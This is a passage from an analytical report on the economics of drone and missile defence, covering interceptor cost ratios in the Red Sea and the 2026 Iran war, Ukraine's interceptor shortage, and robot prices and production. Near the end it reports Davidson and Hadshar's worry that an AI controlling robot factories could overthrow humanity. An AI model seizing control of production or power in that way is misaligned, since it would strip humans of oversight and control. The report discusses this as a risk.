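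### What an interception costs

According to Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?*, a factory can mass-produce Shaheds for roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each. The estimate seems plausible, because the American copy, LUCAS, costs $35,000 according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an analysis of US missile stocks at the ceasefire of April 2026.

The missiles that can shoot down a Shahed cost far more than the drone itself. CSIS puts the price of a Sidewinder, a short-range missile that fighter jets carry, at $447,000, and that of the longer-range AMRAAM at $1.03 million. The SM-2, which warships fire, costs $2 million to $2.5 million. Small Wars Journal puts the latest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, at $3.9 million.

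The table below shows the cost-exchange ratios at these prices for a drone that costs between $20,000 and $50,000. It covers both one and two shots per kill, because a crew may fire a second missile in case the first misses.

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio, one shot per kill | Ratio, two shots per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder | $447,000 | 9–22 | 18–45 |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | 21–52 | 41–103 |
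| SM-2 | $2–2.5 million | 40–125 | 80–250 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | 78–195 | 156–390 |

Even in the best case, the defender spends about nine times what the drone cost. The table excludes the cost of flying a fighter jet to meet the drone and the attacker's cost of launching the drone.

The cost ratio depends as much on the price of the drone as on the price of the missile. News reports from the Red Sea often compared a $2 million SM-2 missile with a $2,000 Houthi drone, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If the drone costs $20,000, the ratio is 100 to 1. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* criticises such comparisons and adds that people may underestimate the cost of the weapons Iran supplies to the Houthis.

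The Patriot row describes a rare case. According to *Last Rounds?*, US forces seldom fired Patriots or SM-6s at cheap drones, although the Gulf states may have done so in the first days of the 2026 war. The most quoted comparison, a $4 million missile against a $20,000 drone, is therefore a poor guide to what a typical interception cost the United States.

### Houthi attacks in the Red Sea

The US Navy fired nearly 400 munitions in the first 15 months of its Red Sea campaign, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) gives Vice Admiral Brendan McLane's count of 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s, and a combined 20 Evolved Sea Sparrows and SM-3s. Some of the rest were probably shells, since TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* mentions the destroyers' five-inch guns, which can hit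 aircraft as well as ships.

At $2 million per SM-2 and $4 million per SM-6, the first two groups cost about $560 million. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, cites a much higher Wall Street Journal figure of $1.8 billion for interceptors since October 2023. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because even if all 20 remaining missiles were SM-3s at the highest listed price of $28.7 million, the 220 missiles would have cost only about $1.1 billion. The larger total presumably includes missiles fired by aircraft or by other services.

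The manufacturer was making about 125 SM-6s a year, so 80 SM-6s were nearly eight months of production. Responsible Statecraft estimated that between 2023 and mid-2025 the Navy's stock of SM-2s fell by 3%, SM-6s by 17% and SM-3s by 33%. The estimate included missiles used to defend Israel, and Responsible Statecraft called some of its inputs guesses. The SM-3 is a weapon against ballistic missiles, so drones had little to do with the fall in its stock. The Navy fired around 80 SM-3s during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

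#### Why ships fired expensive missiles at drones

Cheap short-range weapons can defend a warship, but not a tanker it is escorting many miles away. *Cost and Value* also points out that a ship can fire only what its crew loaded in port. Captains load for the worst threats they expect, which in the Red Sea included ballistic and anti-ship missiles. If a drone arrives instead, an expensive missile may be the best weapon on board.

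Ships cannot yet reload these missiles at sea, so a destroyer that empties its launch tubes has to leave. Its captain may therefore care more about how many missiles are left than about their price.

The crew of the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi anti-ship missile with a cheaper weapon, a rapid-fire gun whose shells probably cost less than the missile. But the missile had come within a mile of the ship, endangering the crew and a vessel worth roughly $2 billion.

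By mid-2024 the Navy had shifted towards using cheaper Sidewinders and Hellfire helicopter missiles to shoot down drones. Replacing an SM-2 with a Sidewinder cuts the cost of a shot by about four-fifths. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* confirms that the Navy used fewer of its most expensive interceptors as its crews became more proficient with the alternatives.

#### What the attacks achieved

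The Houthis sank two merchant ships in 2024, the Rubymar and the Tutor, but they had a larger effect by driving other ships away from the Red Sea. About 10% of the world's seaborne trade had passed through it in 2023. Many shipping companies now sent their vessels around southern Africa instead, and shipping costs rose.

The Navy could therefore afford the interceptions and still not make the route safe enough for shipping companies. A shipping line can decide to avoid a route even when the chance of a hit is much lower than a navy would accept. It is hard to say how much the drones contributed to deterring ships, because the Houthis also fired ballistic and anti-ship missiles and used explosive boats.

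### Iranian attacks in the 2026 war

Iran launched over 2,000 drones and at least 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war. After a week, according to *Last Rounds?*, drone launches had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile launches by 90%.

Drone totals for the period up to the ceasefire are inconsistent. The Washington Institute, a US research institute on the Middle East, counts about 4,400 drones launched by Iran and its allied groups before 7 April. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress in May that the United States and its partners had intercepted over 6,000, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) notes. The number intercepted cannot exceed the number launched. Cooper's figure may include drones that arrived after the ceasefire, or count some drones twice because two countries claimed them.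 The Washington Institute may also have missed some launches.

#### The interception rate

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) faced about half of the drones in the Washington Institute's count and published figures daily. On 10 March, its Ministry of Defence reported that it had detected 1,475 drones since the start of the war and intercepted 1,385 (94%), while 90 had fallen on its territory, according to Hit 96.7, a UAE radio station. On that day alone, the defenders stopped only 26 of 35 drones (74%).

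Later totals are less useful. Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept six ballistic missiles, seven cruise missiles, 39 drones* (2026) reported the next day that the country had intercepted 1,514 drones in all. That is 39 more than the number it had detected by the day before, so the new total seems to include the 90 that got through. Aletihad's *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (2026) shows that by 6 April the ministry was describing its total of 2,210 drones as "engaged". Anyone who took that as the number shot down would wrongly conclude that none had got through.

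AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf Arab states, says that defenders intercepted over 90% of all Iranian drones and missiles. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* also describes the rate as high, but relies on reports from two Gulf states. Governments under attack have reasons to exaggerate their success, but a failed defence of cities full of foreign residents with phones would be hard to hide, so a rate of around 90% seems believable.

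If 94% of 4,400 drones had failed, about 270 would have reached the ground where they could do damage.

#### The damage

By 11 March, Iranian attacks had killed six people in the UAE and injured 131. By 6 April the number of injured had risen to 221. These figures cover missiles as well as drones, and some of the injuries may have come from falling debris.

Iran increasingly aimed at economic targets. Nearly 70% of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting over the first three weeks were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or for specific oil sites. The targets included the Shaybah oil field and a refinery on the Red Sea coast.

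Some attacks on US forces also got through. In July, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* described casualties and extensive damage to bases, but judged that the attacks had not diminished US and allied operations. AGSI concludes that Iran largely failed to coerce its neighbours into pressuring Washington. On this evidence, the defence worked, at least against the rate of launches Iran could manage.

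However, a defence can intercept most attacks and still suffer a serious loss, since one hit on a scarce radar would matter more than dozens of hits on empty desert. The United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD, its system for intercepting ballistic missiles at high altitude, and CSIS considers it possible that several were damaged or lost.

#### Which interceptors ran short

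US forces had fired about 1,700 Patriot, 200 THAAD and 150 Standard interceptors (a family that includes the SM-2, SM-3 and SM-6) by August, according to officials in a news report that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Defense Department has not published exact numbers.

Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that CSIS estimated in July that 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors remained, about a third of the prewar stock, and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors out of 452. The Patriot estimate fits the other figures fairly well. CSIS had put the prewar stock at 2,330, and Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports 172 deliveries in the fiscal year. Subtracting 1,700 from the prewar stock and adding the deliveries leaves about 800. Three sources also told CNN's Winkie and Cohen that CSIS's estimates were close to the government's internal ones.

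But Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* cites another CNN report that US forces had used nearly 80% of their THAAD interceptors and roughly half of their Patriots. CSIS's figures imply that they had used a larger share of their Patriots, with up to 67% of Patriots and 48% of THAADs gone. If about 200 THAAD interceptors were 80% of the stock, the United States would have started the war with only about 250.

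US forces fired Patriot, THAAD and Standard missiles mainly at ballistic missiles, against which these interceptors have no good substitute, so cheap drones did not directly cause most of this shortage. The shortage is therefore good evidence about magazine depth, but much weaker evidence that Shaheds can exhaust a rich country's Patriot stocks.

The drones did help the missiles indirectly. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* argues that they kept defenders under constant strain while Iran saved its more expensive missiles for selected targets. The Washington Institute describes attacks that combined drones and missiles to give defenders too many objects to track. A radar crew tracking 50 drones may have less time to deal with five ballistic missiles arriving among them.

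The drones used up a different stock of munitions, because US and Gulf forces did not have enough cheap interceptors and shot drones down with guns on helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft, and with air-to-air missiles. Firing one AMRAAM air-to-air missile at each of 4,400 drones would cost about $4.5 billion, while the drones would have cost Iran between $88 million and $220 million. CSIS considers firing a $1 million missile better than letting a drone through, but not a long-term solution.

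In April, CSIS described the supply of air-to-air missiles as abundant, but this may have changed by December. TASS's *White House dismisses NYT report of weapons shortages* relays a New York Times report that the US military was running low on some of the air-to-air missiles it used against Iranian drones. The White House and the Pentagon denied it. TASS is a Russian state agency with an obvious interest in the story, but the original report came from an American newspaper. If the report is correct, cheap drones had begun to deplete even a stock of missiles that had seemed large.

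### Russian raids on Ukraine

Ukraine has to stop drones and ballistic missiles with far fewer interceptors than US forces and their partners have. It has received about 600 Patriot interceptors since 2022, according to *Six Reasons*. US forces and their partners reportedly fired more than that in the first three days of the war with Iran.

Fakti.bg's *Ukraine is running low on missiles for Patriot systems*, a Bulgarian summary of British and American reports from late November 2026, cites a Ukrainian official who told The Washington Post that the country had ten Patriot missiles on 7 October and only a few after further attacks. Deliveries in 2026 averaged 12 a month. President Zelensky said Ukraine needed around 150.

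The figure of 150 missiles a month is Ukraine's own estimate, and officials who are asking for missiles have a reason to emphasise the shortage. But 150 a month is 1,800 a year, nearly three times the 650 or so that Lockheed Martin was making for all its customers, and even half of Ukraine's estimate would exceed that output. If Lockheed reaches its planned 2,000 a year by 2030, Ukraine's stated need would leave 200 for everyone else.

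More money would not have produced these missiles in time for the winter. On 30 October the United States approved a possible sale of 500 Patriot missiles for $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each, with Canada, Germany and Norway paying. They would last Ukraine a little over three months at the rate it wants, and Zelensky warned that they might not start arriving for several years. Ukraine's allies had already paid for about 60 others, which were still waiting for US authorisation to ship. Part of the shortage was therefore due to a political choice about who should get the existing missiles.

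Russia continued to attack Ukraine's energy system. One raid in late November hit facilities in six regions, and Ukraine expected further strikes on power plants. Ukraine cannot move a power plant out of range, and the harm to a city without heating in winter far exceeds the price of the missing interceptor.

The shortage was worst for defence against ballistic missiles, which Ukraine has few other ways to stop. It has been able to rely on much cheaper weapons against slower drones.

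### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

#### Microphones and guns

Shahed drones have loud engines, so Ukraine listens for them with networks of microphones. They also fly slowly for aircraft. When several microphones pick up the same drone, software can estimate its position and course, and commanders can send mobile gun teams to wait along the route. The teams drive trucks armed with machine guns or small cannons, whose ammunition costs very little compared with a missile.

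Russian crews have responded by flying drones too high for machine guns to hit. Faster drones also give gunners less time to shoot. A gun team that can hit targets within 1.5 km has about a minute to fire at a drone passing directly overhead at 180 km/h, but only 20 seconds if it flies at 540 km/h. Russia has begun using jet-powered drones, and Fakti.bg cites an Associated Press report that Ukraine lacks enough of the US-made weapons that can intercept them.

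The US equivalent of a gun team is C-RAM, a radar-controlled rapid-fire gun adapted from a naval one. CSIS calls it excellent for protecting a particular place, but its shells fall back to the ground, which limits its use in cities.

#### Aircraft with guided rockets

Aircraft can reach drones that fly too high for a gun team, and can move to wherever the drones are coming from. APKWS, a US weapon, makes it cheaper to shoot drones down from aircraft by adding a laser seeker to an ordinary unguided helicopter rocket. Someone points a laser at the drone, and the rocket steers towards the reflected light.

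Using rockets instead of Sidewinder missiles saves money because a slow drone does not require a Sidewinder's speed and sensors. The aircraft still has to find the drone and get close to it. Pilots can stay in the air only for a limited time, so in a raid that lasts all night, the crews may be exhausted before the rockets run out.

#### Interceptor drones

Defenders can use cheap interceptor drones instead of missiles to stop attack drones. A radar or a microphone network shows the operator roughly where to fly. The operator then finds the attacker with the interceptor's camera and steers the interceptor into it or detonates a charge close by. Software can take over for the last part of the chase, as it does in some FPV drones.

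The United States has two such weapons, Anduril's Roadrunner and Raytheon's Coyote. CSIS describes both as low-cost but gives no prices. Ukraine uses smaller models.

Cheap enough interceptor drones would turn the cost-exchange ratio in the defender's favour even if most of them missed. If each one costs $3,000 and one in three hits, a kill costs $9,000 on average, and the ratio against a Shahed is between 0.18 and 0.45. Even against a $20,000 Shahed, the low end of the price range, the defender could use six interceptors per kill and still spend less than the attacker.

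A few expensive shots can still make the cost ratio bad for the defence as a whole. Suppose interceptor drones make 90% of the kills and AMRAAMs make the other 10%, with one missile per kill. The average kill then costs about $111,000, or 3.2 times the price of a $35,000 attack drone. The AMRAAMs' share would have to fall below about 2.5% for the defender to spend less than the attacker. The interceptor drones' share of kills therefore matters as much as their price, and bad weather or faster attack drones could quickly reduce that share.

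Short-range interceptor drones also have difficulty covering a long border, because they have to start near the attacker's route. If each crew can cover a strip 20 km wide, a border of 1,000 km needs 50 crews, and an attacker who sends 200 drones through one strip faces only one of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe described the same problem for a thinly guarded front. Warning from microphones or radar helps if crews further back can move in time.

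All these weapons work best against slow, low-flying targets. None can replace a Patriot against a ballistic missile, so they would save only the expensive interceptors that defenders would otherwise fire at drones.

### Whether the cost-exchange ratio is the right measure

*Cost and Value* makes the best case against judging air defence by the ratio of interceptor cost to drone cost, which ignores the value of what the interceptor protects. A $2 million SM-2 defending a $2 billion destroyer is worth its price if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by more than 0.1 percentage points, even without counting the crew's lives.

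The argument is clearly right about a single decision to fire, since no captain should let a drone hit the ship because the missile costs too much. It is weaker when the drone's target is worth less than the interceptor, such as an empty warehouse, and an attacker with many drones can attack many such targets. The defender can let some drones through, but only if somebody can tell in time where they are going.

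Rich countries can also afford to spend more on air defence than their attackers spend on weapons. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that replacing the missile defence interceptors used against Iran up to 1 August would cost $13.1 billion, which is less than 1% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027. Even 6,000 Iranian drones at $50,000 each would have cost only $300 million, but the two costs are not directly comparable because most of the expensive interceptors were used against ballistic missiles.

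A wealthy defender can also spend money on attack. *Cost and Value* accepts that the United States could not keep shooting down every Houthi missile forever, and describes air defence as a way to gain time to end the threat by other means. In 2026, US and Israeli forces destroyed many of Iran's ballistic missile launchers, and demand for interceptors fell sharply as Iranian launches declined. Iran may also have been holding weapons back for a longer war, and the two explanations are difficult to separate without knowing how many drones it had left.

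#### Stocks and factory time

The main reply to this case is that US forces were running out of missiles, and money could not replace them quickly. Park writes in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that "the problem today isn't money; it's time".

Congress first has to approve the money. In one of Park's examples, the Pentagon then takes six months to sign a contract, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest of the order takes another 11 months. The whole process lasts more than four years.

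Park gives these estimates for restoring US stocks to their prewar levels:

- The Army requested 3,203 Patriots for fiscal year 2027. They would start arriving in May 2029.
- THAAD interceptors would recover by the end of 2029, after a request for 857.
- SM-3s and SM-6s would recover by early 2029, although the Navy used relatively few.

The Congressional Budget Office is less optimistic. It estimates that replacing some interceptors would probably take at least five years, even with higher production. A simple calculation gives a similar figure for Patriots. The United States was receiving about half of the 650 made each year, so replacing 1,700 at that rate would take 5.2 years. Receiving half of 2,000 a year would cut that to 1.7 years, but Lockheed does not expect to make 2,000 a year until 2030.

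Spending more does eventually help, but the parts take time to make. In July 2026 Lockheed received a seven-year, $58.6 billion contract for Patriots, and it plans to raise THAAD production capacity from 96 a year to 400. According to Gulf News, the biggest constraint is solid rocket motors, which a second company has begun supplying for Patriots.

The low stocks resulted partly from earlier choices. *Six Reasons* traces them to the end of the Cold War, after which the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge and the number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. Manufacturers kept little spare capacity because it seemed wasteful. The armed services also preferred to spend on ships and aircraft, which serve for 30 years in public view, while missiles sit in a bunker. The shortage suggests that a rich country has to spend the money years before it needs the missiles.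 It does not show that wealth is useless against cheap weapons, because the United States could have afforded deeper stocks before 2026.

#### How much the shortage mattered

*The Munitions Reckoning* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that in July 2026 President Trump shelved plans to escalate against Iran, partly because interceptor stocks were low. If the report is accurate, Iran limited what the much richer United States was willing to do, even though most Iranian weapons never reached their targets.

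Trump said in September that the United States had more munitions than it could ever use, but the Defense Department's inspector general cited an internal assessment that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". The Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organisation, says the shortage is real but limited to advanced interceptors and long-range attack missiles. The military still had plenty of artillery shells and ordinary bombs, but these cannot shoot down a ballistic missile.

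CSIS consistently found that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of the war with Iran, and that the danger lay in a later war, especially one with China. Europe was short of advanced interceptors by August, when a US defence official and a NATO official called the shortage "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026). They mainly blamed the war with Iran and worried about how NATO countries would cope with a Russian attack.

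## What robots cost and who can build them in quantity

Ukraine depends on Lockheed Martin for Patriot interceptors, but more than 160 companies make its FPV drones, according to *Стоимость как стратегический инструмент*, a survey of drone prices by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Small workshops can assemble these drones from commercial motors, cameras and batteries, so a country's ability to fight with robots may depend more on its civilian industry than on its arms manufacturers.

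### Prices in 2026

Sources disagree about the price of an armed ground robot. Soldier Systems reports that the manufacturer of the Droid TW 12.7, the machine-gun robot that reportedly held a Ukrainian position for 45 days, puts its price at around $29,000. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives a range of $10,000 to $30,000. The lower end is hard to believe, because even the Termit, which mostly carries cargo, cost about $12,000 on average in mid-2025, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost*. The basic version of the Tanchik, a similar armed robot, costs 1.6 million hryvnias (dev.ua's *The Tanchik Droid 12.7 NRC has become available*), or about $38,000.

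Prices for humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, have to be estimated from company revenue. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026 and earned about $294 million, or roughly $30,000 per robot. The average price was lower if the revenue included other products. *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026) reports that UBTech, another Chinese company, earned $87.6 million from 921 full-size humanoids and related services. Its average price was therefore at most about $95,000.

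American ground robots cost far more. The Marine Corps and an Army Ranger regiment are spending nearly $25 million on "more than a dozen" IBEX vehicles, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. If they are buying 13, each costs about $1.9 million, although the contract may include support.

| Machine | Approximate price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small FPV drone | $350–470 | UNN |
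| Larger FPV drone | $710–1,410 | UNN |
| Termit cargo robot (2025) | $12,000 | Defence Blog |
| Droid TW 12.7, armed | $29,000 | Soldier Systems |
| Tanchik, armed | $38,000 | dev.ua |
| AgiBot humanoid, unarmed | $30,000 | City News Service |
| IBEX ground robot (US) | $1.9 million | UNITED24 Media |

The IBEX is meant to do more by itself than a typical Ukrainian robot, which a person steers. A Ukrainian company commander claimed in Novyny.LIVE's *$10K Ukrainian combat robots outperform $400K Western systems* (2026) that the cheap robots are better, though he uses them himself and is not a neutral source. But a robot that costs 40 times as much would have to be more than 40 times as effective to be the better buy under Lanchester's linear law, and more than 1,600 times as effective under the square law.

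Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, wants humanoid-like robots costing $10,000 to $20,000 each to do the infantry's most dangerous jobs, according to *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* (Mukhina, 2026). He thinks Ukraine needs tens of thousands of them. The price is a target, and AgiBot's revenue suggests that it would be low even for a robot not built for combat.

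### What the price leaves out

A successful FPV drone strike costs much more than a single drone because most missions fail. At the 10–15% success rate that front-line operators reported to CSIS, the smallest models cost about $2,300 to $4,700 per successful mission, not counting pay for the crew of three to six people.

The largest hidden cost of a ground robot may also be its crew. haqqin.az's *Секретное оружие ВСУ*, citing The Telegraph, reports that the Droid can defend a position that usually takes three to six soldiers. Every two days it left for about four hours so that a crew some 4 km behind the front could recharge and service it. Covering the position during those absences, about 8% of the time, would have required a second robot.

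Suppose an army uses two Droids per position and each lasts six months, so the robots cost $116,000 a year per position. Suppose each position also needs five people, three to operate the robots in shifts and two to service them. The table compares this with ordinary infantry in a poorer army, where a soldier costs $20,000 a year, and a richer one, where a soldier costs $100,000. The soldier costs, crew size and robot lifespan are illustrative assumptions.

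| Yearly cost of holding one position | Poorer army | Richer army |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six soldiers | $60,000–120,000 | $300,000–600,000 |
| Two robots with their own crew | $216,000 | $616,000 |
| Two robots sharing a crew with two other positions | $149,000 | $283,000 |

On these assumptions, robots save money only for the richer army, and only if each crew covers several positions. Halving the price of the robots would save $58,000 a year. Sharing each crew among several positions saves the richer army $333,000, so software that lets one person supervise several robots may be worth more than a cheaper robot.

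The example leaves out ammunition, spare batteries, radio links and the surveillance drone overhead. It also leaves out the cost of training soldiers, treating the wounded and supporting the families of the dead. A robot that costs more than infantry can still be worth buying if an army cannot find the infantry. Axe writes that Ukraine lacks tens of thousands of trained infantry for its 150 line brigades, and he thinks the country has no choice but to rely on robots.

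Robots are harder to repair when they don't share parts. Ukraine has about 550 models of ground robot from 270 manufacturers, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026). A Ukrainian officer complained that they have different motors, power connectors, and even nuts and bolts. A unit with ten broken robots may therefore be unable to build one working robot from their parts. The variety probably helped designers try out ideas quickly, but it makes a large fleet less useful than one of the same size with common parts.

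### How many robots Ukraine builds

RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* estimates that Ukraine produced around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, while Vision of Humanity estimates nearly 5 million drones. Ukraine planned to produce 7 million in 2026. More than 65% of them, or about 4.6 million, were to be FPV drones, according to a Times report relayed in Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026).

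Ukraine's drone contracts suggest that it can pay for a large part of this. In the first half of the year, the Defence Ministry signed contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (about $7.9 billion), more than twice as much as a year earlier (*Defence Ministry contracts over UAH 333 billion worth of drones* (2026)).

Ground robots are much less numerous. The ministry planned to contract 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than double the 2025 total (Military Times, *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers*, 2026). By 20 July it had contracted just over 22,000, and manufacturers had delivered "thousands" of them (*Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems*, 2026). Some reports treat the 25,000 target as the number of robots the army already had.

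Even 25,000 robots would be only about 21 per kilometre of a 1,200 km front, and most of the robots under contract are for logistics. Tencore, which makes the Termit, has delivered more than 4,000 robots, according to Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*.

### China's manufacturing lead

Ukraine has the most experience using robots in war, but China has a far larger industry for making them. Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. American factories installed almost 38,500 and German ones just under 25,000. These are mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble. They would be useless in a battle, but they matter because they make cars, electronics and potentially other robots. Foreign suppliers provided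 about 159,000 of the robots installed in China.

Chinese companies also sell most of the world's humanoids. Two research firms counted shipments in the first half of 2026:

| | Counterpoint Research | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|
| World total | over 22,000 | about 19,100 |
| AgiBot | about 9,700 | 8,400 |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 5,900 |
| Forecast for all of 2026 | over 50,000 | around 60,000 |

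The first count comes from The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) and the second from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The counts may differ because companies disagree about what a humanoid is. Unitree objects to counting AgiBot's wheeled models, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). On either count, the two companies together shipped roughly three-quarters of the world's humanoids. American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500 in 2025, according to RUSI.

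Humanoid shipments are still small for a war. Counterpoint's forecast for total shipments in 2026 is about twice the number of robots that Ukraine tried to contract in six months. But China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so a government that wanted more could order from many companies at once.

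### Magnets, actuators and batteries

A robot moves its joints with actuators, which combine an electric motor with gears and usually a sensor. Most small, powerful motors contain permanent magnets, which keep their magnetism without electricity. A current through a coil creates a magnetic field that pushes against the magnets and turns the motor. The strongest permanent magnets contain rare earths, a group of metals that are difficult to separate and refine.

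Andreas Urbanski, a former Google and Airbus employee, writes in a RUSI article that China makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and actuators. A country that assembles its own actuators may still depend on China for the magnets inside them. China has tightened its export controls on rare earths since 2025. Delayed shipments stopped production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and nearly stopped production at German car suppliers.

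China's robot makers have another advantage because they can buy batteries, motors and sensors from suppliers that already make them in enormous quantities for the country's electric-car industry. This may help explain why, according to Urbanski, the parts for a Western humanoid cost nearly three times as much.

A shortage matters less when the missing part is expensive than when it is unavailable. The price of fibre-optic cable for drones rose in early 2026 and swung by a factor of two to six, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones* (2026). Ukrainian manufacturers had signed fixed-price contracts and risked losing money on every drone. The cable was still for sale, so the ministry could solve the problem by agreeing to adjust the contract prices. By April it had already received about 344,000 fibre-optic drones that year, or 92% of the total for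 2025.

Money would help much less if China refused to sell magnets. Other countries could recycle magnets, draw on stockpiles, or design motors that need fewer magnets, but replacing most of the world's supply would probably take years. A rich country might prefer to pay for spare magnet-making capacity in advance, as it might have done with missile factories.

China's potential drone output is much harder to estimate than its share of magnets. Urbanski cites an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year, about 140 times Ukraine's planned output for 2026. It seems doubtful that China could find explosives and crews for so many, but even 5% of that number would be nearly 50 million.

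### Whether a large budget can buy quantity quickly

At Ukrainian prices, the Pentagon's request of roughly $54 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027 would pay for about 1.4 million Tanchiks, or more than 100 million small FPV drones. However, the Pentagon could not buy that many Tanchiks, because nobody produces them in such numbers.

American deliveries have been slow even for modest orders. By mid-2026, according to RUSI, the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems it had ordered under its drone initiative. It committed just over $115 million to ground robots in fiscal year 2026, enough to buy about 3,000 Tanchiks, but it preferred more complex machines.

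Ukraine's experience is more encouraging for a buyer with money. After European countries took over from the United States in funding Ukraine's defence, its defence ministry bought far more drones. *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (UA.News, 2026) reports that by October 2026, FPV drone contracts were 54% above the total for all of 2025 and deliveries had risen nearly 3.7 times. These are the ministry's own figures, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

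Ukraine could expand this quickly because it already had the companies. Military Times reports that Brave1, the state-backed technology group, had around 300 ground-robot companies in its network in early 2026, compared with none in 2022, and had given developers 175 grants. Front-line units can order directly from manufacturers through a state marketplace, where delivery takes nine days on average. So a large budget can buy robots in quantity within months if factories exist and are short of orders. Building the industry from almost nothing took Ukraine about four years, even with the urgency of war.

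A richer country might scale up production faster by copying proven designs. Urbanski suggests using the skills and suppliers of the Western car industry, though he admits that car plants are set up to make the same model for years, while Ukrainian developers change their drones within weeks. If a country bought ten million drones at once, the enemy could learn to jam them all. It may do better to pay for factories that can change models quickly and to keep only a moderate stock of drones.

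### What humanoids can physically do

Sales figures are weak evidence of whether a humanoid could replace a soldier or a worker. In El Diario Web's breakdown of Counterpoint's figures by use, entertainment and performances account for 33.6%, data collection and research for 27%, guiding people in public places for 19%, manufacturing for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%. Many of the robots used for data collection and research produce recordings of movement for training other robots.

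Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, reports more than 70% of shipments going to "industrial and commercial applications". The two sets of figures may be compatible if entertainment and guiding count as commercial uses, since Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guiding, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70.3%. Fewer than one in five humanoids in Counterpoint's count do physical work in factories or warehouses.

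The robots that do work there mostly handle simple, repeated tasks. UBTech's robots carry materials, load, unload and sort. The company uses both remote control and AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, so it is unclear how much the robots do without a person. Humanoids still have difficulty with long tasks that have many steps, according to El Diario Web. Urbanski cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that AI robots fail at nine out of ten everyday tasks.

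A robot that fails at everyday tasks can still be dangerous. The Droid has no hands and could not open a jar, but it can fire a heavy machine gun. Urbanski expects four-legged robots, aircraft and boats to do the fighting, and mentions a Chinese robot dog that carries four anti-tank missiles. Amir (2026) also expects, in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, that cost and technical limits will favour simpler wheeled machines.

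Humanoids might matter more in factories than at the front. Most factory equipment is designed for people, so a robot with good enough hands could use it without anyone rebuilding the factory. If robots could also do all the work of making more robots, production would no longer depend on the supply of human workers.

### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explore this possibility in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They assume that AI can already do people's mental work cheaply and ask how fast physical production could then grow. Their argument applies to all three kinds of robotic opponent, but most directly to AI-directed forces. They worry that the leading country could gain a decisive military advantage, and that an AI in control of the new factories could overthrow humanity sooner.

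In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI advise on each step. They estimate that better workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, for a one-time increase of roughly tenfold.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of mines, factories and machines would make the parts for more factories and machines, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar note that small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, and Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double as quickly. This stage is by far the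 most speculative, and a robotic army would not need it.

#### How fast robots might double

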